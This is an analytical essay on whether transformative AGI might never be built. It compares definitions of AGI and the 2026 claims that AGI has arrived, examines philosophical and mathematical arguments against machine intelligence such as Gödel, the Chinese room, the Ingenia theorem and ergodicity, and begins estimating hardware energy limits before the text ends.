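# Whether transformative AGI might never be built, and how likely each reason is

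## What the claim says and the ways it could be false

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Most past AI was narrow. A chess program, for example, could only play chess. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* traces the term to an unfashionable group of researchers in the 1990s who still wanted to build thinking machines. The term has since spread to company boardrooms and guided trillions of dollars of investment.

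Transformative AGI might never be built. Most AGI forecasts are about when it will arrive, and people who argue over 2030 or 2050 assume that someone will build it eventually. But general machine intelligence could turn out to be impossible, or too expensive to run. People could decide to stop, or a war could destroy the industry needed to build it. Each reason has its own kind of evidence and its own probability.

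The assumption also has weaker and stronger forms. The strong form, at issue here, is that someone will build transformative AGI. AGI is *transformative* when it can do nearly all economically valuable tasks at about the cost of human labor or less, and is widely used.

### Three definitions

The claim's wording comes from an essay contest. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) invited essays on the probability of AGI by January 1, 2043. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less", and acknowledged in the same footnote that AGI is "notoriously thorny" to define.

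*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), a contest entry, calls this standard "transformative AGI" because plain "AGI" could also mean something slower, more expensive or less versatile. On its reading, the systems must already be in large-scale use by the date in question. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders inferred this from the contest's interest in existential risk: if the danger comes from machines doing ordinary jobs in bulk, it requires large-scale use. A superhuman system that costs too much to run would not qualify, nor would a cheap one with large gaps in its abilities, nor self-driving vehicles that put every professional driver out of work. Physical tasks count, so the paper's list of necessary steps includes cheap and capable robots.

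The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a definition that is stricter on quality but looser on nearly everything else. The system must be on sale. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

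The statements in September 2026 that AGI has arrived rely on a looser standard. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and said that "AGI has arrived". Neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, according to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026). In press reports quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim to AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy,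 cyber skills improve*, and Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the term "very poorly defined" days earlier.

We have to infer what the two men meant from their earlier remarks. R&D World (2026) reported that in the spring Brockman put himself at "70 to 80% there" and expected an AGI with uneven abilities that could still do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer. Huang's working definition at the time was an AI agent that makes a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, though he gave 100,000 such agents no chance of building Nvidia. The clearest written version of the computer-task standard is in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, where the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He says this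 excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs.

| | Contest (transformative AGI) | Forecasting panel | Computer-task version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Nearly all valuable tasks, physical ones included | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Most intellectual tasks done on a computer |
| Quality | Good enough to perform the task | Better than a 90th-percentile professional | As good as most experts |
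| Cost | About human cost or less | Up to 5 times human cost | No limit |
| Use | At work on a large scale | On sale | No requirement |

A system that did all desk work better than the best lawyers and engineers, but for three times their pay, would meet the forecasting panel's definition. It would fail the contest's definition because it is too expensive and can't do physical work. A cheap fleet of robots and software that did nearly every job about as well as an average worker would arguably meet the contest's definition and fail the panel's. Since a system can meet either definition without meeting the other, a probability for one doesn't limit the probability for the other.

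Astra is a real example of this. It may well meet the computer-task standard. Business Standard reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of completing multi-step workflows. These scores don't measure the share of a job Astra can do, but a system that fails more than half of a workflow test is unlikely to outdo strong professionals at nine tenths of the work in every office occupation. Astra also does no physical work, such as plumbing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, uses a list of ten tasks as his test. He said in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) that Astra manages one or two of them, and that "declaring victory without a definition simply muddies the waters."

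In November, after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made together with the company's model Claude, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) noted that he named no model and gave no specific evidence. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reproduces posts in which Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that there is still no car that drives itself in all conditions and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do untaught. This is a serious objection if driving and housework are among the tasks that count, but irrelevant if only work at a computer does.

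### Whether "AGI" names anything

Some critics think that even careful definition cannot make the term AGI useful. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call it a "vague signifier" whose definitions mostly suit the people offering them. They compare two definitions from OpenAI. The company's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while a leaked agreement with Microsoft set the threshold at $100 billion in profit. A popular product could earn that much without outperforming humans at most of their work. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) offers no definition of its own because its subject is the dispute over the term.

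LeCun objects to the word "general". *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) quotes him as saying that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", in people or in machines. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, gives the argument at length. It argues that Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, is bad at chess by any standard other than the human one, because a program that beats him easily is not hard to write. People feel general, on this view, because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough of any of these, and that under real limits people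 can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Even if LeCun is right, that doesn't refute the claim, because transformative AGI only has to do the sort of work that people already do, not solve every possible problem. The goal that Goldfeder and colleagues propose in place of AGI is a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do. That is a higher bar for capability than the contest's, so someone who thinks it reachable has given no reason to doubt that machines could do the work.

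Their more serious objection is about measurement. Testing the charter definition would require a benchmark for an ever-growing set of tasks, and the contest's standard of "nearly all" valuable tasks has the same problem. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) tries to fix this by scoring systems on a fixed scale, with GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a vote instead, and its question resolves "yes" if more than half of its panel agree that AGI exists. That makes the question decidable, but it also makes it partly a forecast of what a panel will think.

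Without a definition, "AGI by 2100" could mean several different claims, each with its own probability. Suppose a forecaster thinks the computer-task version is 95% likely by then and the contest's version 60% likely (invented numbers), but cannot tell which one the questioner means. If she gives each reading even odds, her answer is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%, which is not her estimate for either version. The definition can make a large difference in practice. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the date by which respondents gave even odds moved from 2047 to 2116 when the question changed from machines doing all tasks to the full automation of all occupations.

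So Hanna and Bender's objection is a good reason to discard any estimate that comes without a definition, but not to lower estimates that include one.

### A claim with no date

Even with the definition fixed, the claim says that transformative AGI will exist at some time without saying when. One working example would prove it, but no finite wait can refute it, because someone who still has no transformative AGI in 2500 can expect it by 2600. A long wait can only make the claim less probable.

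Forecasters therefore ask about dated versions, which the calendar will settle. Let T be the year in which transformative AGI comes into wide use, and let T be infinite if that never happens. The claim is that T is finite. A dated version is that T is no later than, say, 2100, and the probability that the dated version fails has two parts:

P(T > 2100) = P(2100 < T < ∞) + P(T = ∞)

The probability that transformative AGI is not built by a given date combines the probability that it comes later and the probability that it never comes. Surveys usually report only the total. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AGI, as the institute defines it, an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. That leaves a 20% chance that it does not arrive by then, so on this forecast the chance that it never comes is at most 20%. Nobody knows how much of the 20% belongs to "never", and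 some of it may cover cases in which such AI exists but the panel cannot agree that it does.

Someone can consistently think that transformative AGI is very unlikely by a given date but likely eventually. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%, yet in the same essay they call AGI possible and likely and say they are investing their careers in it.

Some obstacles would only delay transformative AGI, possibly past a stated date, while others would prevent it permanently. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate about a 10% chance of a severe depression in twenty years, and an even chance that such a depression would push AGI past 2043. This risk lowers their estimated probability of AGI by 2043 by about 5%, but it has almost no effect on whether AGI ever arrives, because economies recover. A ban that lapsed after eighty years would also be a delay. To prevent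 AGI permanently, a ban would have to hold for as long as anyone was able to break it.

### Defeaters and the routes to falsity

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, allows for such obstacles in the claim itself, defending the premise "There will be AI (before long, absent defeaters)". By "AI" he means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, judged by behaviour alone, and by "before long" he means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings who are able to build AI from doing so, such as disasters, disinclination or active prevention. He doesn't count everything that would prevent AI as a defeater, because that would make the premise almost trivially true.

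A footnote carries much of the weight. Chalmers assumes that someone who has the capacity to do a thing, wants to enough, and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. Defeaters therefore come in two kinds. A motivational defeater is a lack of sufficient will: people could build AI and choose not to. A situational defeater is a bad set of circumstances, such as the aftermath of a nuclear war. With both kinds set aside, the premise comes down to a statement about capacity, which Chalmers supports in part by arguing that people will be able to emulate a brain. Bringing the defeaters back in gives a way to count the failures:

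P(never) = P(the capacity never exists) + P(the capacity exists and something permanently blocks its use)

Chalmers notes that a resource limit can be classed as either a lack of capacity or an unfavourable circumstance. Suppose engineers know exactly how to build AGI, but one copy would need the output of a power station. They might lack the capacity to build it, or they might have the capacity but be in unfavourable circumstances. Chalmers says the blurry line does not matter much for his purposes. It does not change the total probability here either, provided each limit is counted only once. How long the limit lasts does matter, because a shortage of generators ends when someone builds more, while a limit set by physics is permanent.

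That power-hungry machine would satisfy Chalmers's premise, but the claim would still be false, because he sets no limit on cost and does not require wide use. His credence of "somewhere over one-half" in human-level AI before 2100 is therefore for something easier to achieve than transformative AGI.

There are six routes to falsity to weigh, and most of them can cause a delay as well as a permanent failure.

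- General machine intelligence might be impossible in principle. The capacity would then never exist, and waiting would not help.
- It might be possible, but nobody finds a method by which a machine can learn it from a feasible amount of data and experience. A search that has failed so far could still succeed in 2200.
- Hardware might fall short, through the physics of chips or the supply of chips and electricity. This is the resource limit that Chalmers leaves on the line.
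- The economics might fail. Investors could stop paying before the work is done, or AGI could exist and go on costing more than the people it was meant to replace. In that last case there is AGI and no transformative AGI.
- People might hold it back deliberately, by law, by treaty or by common refusal. For those who agree with the restraint this is a motivational defeater; for those whom others stop, it is a situational one.
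- A disaster might end the effort. It would have to leave nobody able to take the work up again, and most disasters, even terrible ones, would not.

The routes overlap. A ban is easier to enforce if AGI needs enormous data centres, and easier to pass if AGI seems likely to make little profit. Adding up the six probabilities would therefore count some futures twice.

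## Theoretical arguments that machines cannot be generally intelligent

Human brains already do all the cognitive work that AGI would have to do, and as far as anyone can tell, they consist of ordinary matter. General intelligence is therefore physically possible, and people who think machines can't have it need to explain what brains have that no machine could. Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have offered several explanations since the 1960s. If one of them is right, transformative AGI will never exist, regardless of chip prices or laws.

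### The case for possibility

Chalmers develops the observation about brains into what he calls the emulation argument. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior.

1. A human brain is a machine.
2. Within centuries, people will have the ability to emulate one.
3. An emulated brain would count as human-level AI.
4. So human-level AI will exist within centuries, unless a defeater intervenes.

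In this argument, a machine is a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Hearts and kidneys seem to be machines in this sense, and biology gives little reason to treat the brain differently. People who deny that the brain is a machine mainly do so by holding that a nonphysical mind changes what the brain does, a view that goes back to Descartes. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence for this strong form of it. Even if it were true, engineers might find a way to emulate or create the nonphysical processes. He still doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled, given how little anyone knows about the brain and consciousness.

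The prediction that people will be able to emulate a brain rests partly on physics. Chalmers holds that a simulation can follow physical processes at the smallest scale as closely as one likes, so a big enough simulation could emulate any machine. This argument doesn't establish how soon that could happen. When a critic objected that the brain might be too complex to emulate any time soon, Chalmers gave what he called "seat-of-the-pants estimates". He thought that by 2100 people would probably be able to simulate individual brain cells, their connections and how those connections change. He allowed a second century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout, and a third for the body and its surroundings.

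Since Chalmers judges intelligence by behaviour, an emulation that writes, plans and argues as a person does counts as AI.

Such an emulation might still be too expensive to count as transformative AGI. The brain is evidence that general intelligence can be cheap, but nobody has to manufacture brains, and engineers might never build a machine that is as cheap.

Chalmers also argues that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a good objection. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a billion billion, everyone who wondered about the odds would live on such a planet, so our existence is little evidence of how easily it evolves. The separate evolution of clever animals such as octopuses is some evidence that intelligence isn't so hard to evolve. In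 his reply, Chalmers accepted that such doubts make the evolutionary argument secondary to the one from brain emulation, which doesn't depend on how likely intelligence was to evolve.

### Gödel's theorem

The oldest mathematical argument against machine minds is based on a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic fails to prove some true sentence of arithmetic. For a system F, he constructed a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, F would be inconsistent. So a consistent F does not prove G, and since that is what G states, G is true.

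The philosopher J.R. Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, in 1994, used this result to argue that no computer program can match the human mind. In outline:

1. Any program that does mathematics corresponds to some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, it can't prove its own sentence G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something the program can't, and the same goes for every other program.

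The weak step is the claim that the mathematician can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows her only that if F is consistent, then G is true. An ordinary system of arithmetic can prove the same conditional about itself, so this gives her no advantage over it. To conclude that G is true, she also has to know that F is consistent. She may well know this for a small textbook system, but to refute the idea that her mind works like a program, she needs to know it for the system that captures all of her mathematical reasoning. That system would be enormous, nobody has written it down, and she couldn't check it for hidden contradictions.

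Human reasoning might also contain contradictions. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found one in axioms that Gottlob Frege, an exceptionally careful logician, had spent years refining. If human reasoning is inconsistent, Gödel's theorem does not apply to it. The theorem also does not prevent a machine from making mathematical guesses, getting some wrong and correcting them later, as mathematicians do.

Even if the argument works and brains do something that no program can do, an artificial device could do it too by exploiting the same physical processes. Chalmers points out that Penrose still regards the brain as a physical system, one that exploits quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. The computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord has objected that an ordinary computer could never create anything above its own level of computing power. Chalmers replies that this limit applies to a computer confined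 to its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. A program that could observe and manipulate the right processes in nature could direct the assembly of a more powerful machine.

If Penrose were right, today's data centres would be the wrong kind of hardware for AGI, and researchers would first have to find the relevant physics in the brain. That could take a very long time, but it would delay AGI rather than rule it out. It is also unclear why the missing ability would matter for most work, since accountants, and even number theorists, don't have to certify the consistency of their own minds to do their jobs.

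### Knowledge that nobody can write down

In 1972, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI programs that followed explicit rules for handling symbols. He argued that human skill doesn't work that way. A good driver doesn't consult a list of rules about when to brake, and couldn't write a complete one if asked.

Denning (2026), in *Turing's Mistake*, applies a similar argument to current AI. Peter Denning is a prominent computer scientist, and his target is the belief, which he traces to Alan Turing in 1950, that human intelligence can exist in software without a body. The publisher's announcement of the book, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five kinds of tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people have but can't put into words: common sense, everyday dealings with people and things, feelings and perceptions, skills of performance, and culture. His argument goes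 roughly like this:

1. A computer can use knowledge only if someone or something has encoded it in a physical form that the computer can process.
2. Tacit knowledge resists such encoding.
3. Human-level intelligence depends on tacit knowledge.
4. So computers can't reach human-level intelligence.

Denning's best evidence is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write down common sense as a database of facts. After forty years it held 25 million entries, but in Denning's view these fell short of the background knowledge an expert relies on. He also cites a virtuoso violinist who can't tell a pupil how to produce beautiful music.

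Cyc is good evidence that people can't write common sense down, but much weaker evidence that computers can't hold it, because a learning system doesn't need anyone to write it down. Nobody can state the rules they use to tell a photograph of a wolf from one of a husky, yet a neural network can learn the distinction from labelled photographs and store it as millions of numbers that no person could have written. The violinist's skill must also have some physical form in her brain and body, since she still has it the next morning. So the inability to describe a skill doesn't show that no encoding of it exists.

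Denning comes close to granting this himself. He expects neural networks to develop their own tacit knowledge, which people won't be able to read. If a network can acquire knowledge that nobody articulated, the difficulty of articulating human knowledge is no longer a barrier in itself. He could still say that the machine's knowledge will always differ from ours, but that difference matters to the claim about transformative AGI only where it makes the machine worse at the work.

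Dreyfus's own argument is weaker against current systems than against the ones he knew. According to Chalmers, Dreyfus accepted that the brain might be a mechanical system that works below the level of symbols, as networks of simple connected units do. Modern AI consists largely of such networks.

A better version of the objection concerns data. A recording of a violinist captures the sound and perhaps the movement of her hands, but not the pressure of the bow or what she feels through the strings. If the necessary information is missing from every recording, more training on recordings won't supply it. But a robot with good sensors could collect it by practising, as a pupil does. Chalmers gives a similar answer to critics who stress the body and culture. He says engineers can put the AI in a robot body among other intelligent systems, or simulate the surroundings along with the brain, though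 that would take more computation. These requirements make AGI harder and slower to build, but not impossible.

Denning's point about culture would also count against human intelligence. He argues that the context of any conversation rests on earlier conversations, which rest on earlier ones, without end. But a child who grows up in the culture learns to recognize sarcasm without tracing that chain back.

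### Why the Chinese room is about something else

Denning adds that language models only manipulate words and can't understand what they are saying. The best-known argument for a view like this is the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes in the book, copies other shapes as the rules direct, and passes back answers that a native speaker would accept. He follows a program without understanding any Chinese, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

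Searle has to assume that the Chinese room gives good answers, because otherwise it would show only that a bad program doesn't understand Chinese. His conclusion is therefore compatible with a machine that drafts contracts and diagnoses illness as well as any person but understands nothing. Chalmers thinks Searle is wrong about understanding, but sets the dispute aside because systems that act as if they were highly intelligent would change the world whether or not they had minds.

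Someone could argue instead that a machine without understanding will eventually give bad answers. That would be a testable objection to AGI, but the Chinese room does not support it. The thought experiment matters for other questions, such as whether an AI system could suffer.

### A theorem about learning

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists in principle. But they claim to prove that nobody can find such a program by learning from examples of human behaviour, because the search would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

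Their imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, has every advantage. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each example pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour *b* that a person might show in it. Both are strings of zeros and ones, and *n* is the length of the description of a situation. The examples come from a distribution D, which fixes how often each pair turns up. For every situation there is a set B_s of human-like behaviours within the larger set B of all possible behaviours. Dr. Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

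P(A(s) is in B_s) ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the success rate of random guessing, and the program has to beat it by a margin of ε(n). This margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed number d. She also doesn't have to succeed on every try, but her probability of success can't shrink faster than that either.

This is a very low bar. Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours and 16 of them are human-like in each situation. Random guessing would then succeed about 1.56% of the time. If the required margin over guessing is 1/n² and n is 100, a program passes if it succeeds about 1.57% of the time.

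According to the paper's *Ingenia Theorem*, even this problem is intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve it grows faster than any power of n. This assumes, as nearly all computer scientists do, that a large family of notoriously hard problems has no fast solution.

The proof works by turning a problem already known to be hard into Dr. Ingenia's. In the known problem, which they call Perfect-vs-Chance, someone receives samples of n-digit strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a fast program of at most size k predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does better than

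1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c))

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With n = 100 and c = 0.5, that upper limit is about 50.1%, barely better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which case holds. Perfection and coin-tossing look easy to tell apart, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the task is intractable.

Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked. We could give it the labelled strings, treating each string as a "situation" and each label as a "behaviour", run it many times, test every resulting program on fresh samples, and keep the best one. The method would eventually produce a program that does clearly better than chance if a perfect program exists, but it couldn't if none exists. The best program's score would therefore show whether a perfect program exists. That would quickly solve a problem that has no quick solution, so Dr. Ingenia can't have such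 a method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that resembles human thinking only until someone tests it properly. They consider such a system astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

Guerzhoy (2024) replies in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the argument uses the letter D in two ways. When van Rooij and colleagues describe Dr. Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. Their proof, however, requires her method to work for any distribution whose samples a fast program could generate, which is far harder. Human behaviour is a single distribution with a lot of structure. For example, chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly follow grammar. A method could therefore learn human behaviour well and still fail on the strange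 distributions that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard.

Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, and every step still holds. The proof would then show that no machine can learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks learned to do in 2012. It would even show that no machine can learn to separate dark pictures from bright ones. Since machines can do both, the proof can't establish that a *particular* learning problem is intractable. It does establish that no fast method learns everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

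To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would need a mathematical definition of the distribution of human behaviour, which nobody has. Alternatively, they could point out that people can carry out algorithms whose outputs no learner could predict from examples, such as the scrambling functions used in cryptography. Guerzhoy answers that people do such calculations with pen and paper, and that a learner who sees the intermediate steps has an easier task. The training data may also include code for the same algorithm. An AI asked for the output of a scrambling function can run the function.

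Even if the proof were repaired, intractability would describe only how the computation required grows as situations get longer, not how much is required at any particular length, including the length that matters for human jobs. The theorem's standard is also so low that current chatbots appear to meet it on ordinary questions, because their replies are far more likely than a random string of characters to be something a person might have written. Van Rooij and colleagues insist that existing systems fail to meet the standard, which is hard to reconcile with those systems' ordinary output.

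The theorem also does not apply to brain emulation, because Dr. Ingenia sees only behaviour, whereas emulation would draw on brain scans.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is learnable. Every learning method has *inductive biases*, built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others, and it learns well when these suit the data. Networks designed for images, for example, have biases that fit natural photographs. He accepts that people may never discover good biases for AGI, which is a much more modest worry than a proof of impossibility but a more serious one.

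### Complex systems and shifting distributions

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith defend the boldest of these positions, that AGI is mathematically impossible. They have argued this since their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition 2025). In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they restate the argument and answer its critics. The argument depends on the idea of ergodicity.

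Take a system that moves from state to state by a fixed rule T, with a probability attached to every set of states that T leaves unchanged. The system is *ergodic* if any set of states that T maps exactly onto itself has probability 0 or 1. Put less formally, the system doesn't divide into separate regions that it can never leave. George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that in an ergodic system, the average of any well-behaved quantity f along one long history equals its average over all possible states:

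[f(x) + f(Tx) + f(T²x) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹x)] / n → E[f] as n grows

Rolls of a fair die are ergodic. One person who rolls for a year gets an average close to 3.5, and so do a million people who roll once each. In a non-ergodic process the two averages can differ, so one history may be a poor guide to the full set of possible histories.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler stakes everything she has on each round of a game. Half the time her wealth grows by 50%, and half the time it shrinks by 40%. The average factor per round is

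0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05

which looks like growth of 5%. But a typical gambler wins about as often as she loses, and one win and one loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Per round, that is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.95, a loss of about 5%. If many people each start with $100, their average wealth after 100 rounds is expected to be about $13,000, while the typical player has about 50 cents. A few extraordinarily lucky players account for the whole average.

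The argument from here to the impossibility of AGI has four steps.

1. Computers can only run mathematical models, and machine learning gets its models by fitting them to samples of past data.
2. A fitted model comes with a guarantee of good performance only if future data follow the same distribution as the training data.
3. Human intelligence and its surroundings are complex, non-ergodic systems, so the distribution keeps changing and no sample is ever adequate.
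4. So no computer can have general intelligence.

The requirement that the distribution stay the same is a standard assumption in machine learning theory, and systems often do fail when it is violated. But a system can still work without a mathematical guarantee that it will. A doctor trained in one country has no such guarantee that her knowledge will apply in another, but it mostly does, because bodies work in much the same way in both.

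The gamble is non-ergodic but easy to learn. After watching a few hundred rounds, a simple program could work out that each round raises wealth by half or cuts it by two fifths, with equal probability. It could then predict that average wealth grows while the typical player is ruined. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and reply that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which lack such regular patterns. They may be right, but their argument then rests on the further claim that the world has too little stable structure for a machine to learn from, rather than on non-ergodicity. That claim can't be derived from Birkhoff's mathematics.

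That claim also has to be consistent with human intelligence, since people too learn from past experience and live in the same changing world. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they can't appeal to a soul. They say that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that intelligence is this ability. On their own account, then, at least one kind of physical system copes with shifting distributions. It does so because of how it works, and they need to explain why no artificial system could work in the same way.

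Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody could obtain a good enough model of the brain. They call it an unproven conjecture that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system. Even if it were true, they say, simulating a brain would require its governing equations and the starting state of both its surroundings and about 10²⁶ interacting particles. They are surely right that nobody will measure all that. But Chalmers's emulation only has to reproduce roughly how a brain behaves. Brains keep working while constantly replacing their own molecules, so their abilities can't depend on the exact state of every particle. Landgrebe and Smith reply that even partial disturbances, such as intoxication, damage the brain's functioning. This shows that some details matter a great deal, but not that all of them do.

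They also argue that an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and wouldn't be a model that predicts an open environment. The same is true of every person. A nurse, for example, has no complete model of her hospital, yet she does her job. If these limits prevented an exact simulation of her brain from being intelligent, they would prevent her from being intelligent too.

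Landgrebe and Smith are more convincing when they rebut the common argument that neural networks can be intelligent because a large enough one can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. Mathematicians have proved that such a network exists, but the proof does not guarantee that training on limited data will ever find it. In the second edition of their book, they also argue that no training data could ever exist for practical intelligence, which works below the level of consciousness. This is close to Denning's argument about tacit knowledge, but a robot that practises would generate such data for itself.

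They argue that people will never obtain the right model of a complex system. They explicitly do not claim that such a system would be uncomputable once its dynamics were known, and they accept that audits of flawed benchmarks don't prove their argument.

### Impossible in principle, or never found

None of these arguments gives a good reason to think that general machine intelligence is impossible in principle. To get that result, three things would have to be true together. Something beyond any ordinary physical mechanism would have to shape human behaviour. No built device could contain or imitate it. And ordinary work would have to depend on it. A reader might give the first of these 5%, and then even odds to each of the others if the ones before it hold:

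0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 1%

These inputs are judgments, and a convinced Cartesian who started at 40% would end up at 10%. It is also sensible to allow for an argument nobody has thought of yet. For most readers, 1 to 2% seems about right.

The chance that nobody ever finds a workable method deserves a separate number, because it requires nothing strange about physics or the mind, only that people keep searching and failing. Van Rooij and colleagues, like Landgrebe and Smith, are in effect arguing for this kind of failure, since they accept that human intelligence has a natural basis but doubt that anyone can get the right program. Their proofs don't establish that the search will fail, but the concern remains without them. Chalmers, who is on the other side, wrote in 2010 that finding the right algorithms was the biggest bottleneck, and that researchers had repeatedly made optimistic predictions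 about a new method and then been disappointed.

How much larger the number should be depends on whether the failure has to be permanent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that machine learning never leads to AGI and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance that brain emulation and every other approach also fail permanently. Then the probability that nobody ever finds a method is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, a few times the figure for impossibility in principle. The probability that nobody finds one by a date such as 2100 is higher, because on Chalmers's rough schedule emulation would take until well after that.

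## Estimates of hardware limits

Even if someone finds a method that works, the program has to run on machines that people can build and power, at about the price of human labour.

Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs each second (FLOP/s). Developers pay once for each model's *training*, which sets its internal numbers from data. They also pay for *inference*, which means running the finished model, for every hour that the model works.

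### The least energy a computation can use

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. Before the erasure, a memory cell may hold a 0 or a 1. Afterwards it holds a 0, whatever was there before. Two possible states have become one, which lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much, and they gain it as heat. At temperature T, the heat is at least

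E = kT ln 2

At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which is 20 joules a second. That would pay for at most

20 / (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second

Current chips are far less efficient than this. Nvidia's H100, which the industry uses as a standard measure of computing power, performs about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second on 700 watts. Each operation takes 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, about 240 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. A multiplication requires many erasures, but even if it required 4,800, roughly one for each transistor in a sixteen-bit multiplier, the H100 would still use about 50,000 times the minimum energy.

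Silicon chips will probably stop improving long before they reach that floor. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated where. (CMOS is the standard way of building silicon chips.) They split the energy of one operation into the cost of switching transistors and the cost of charging the wires between them:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

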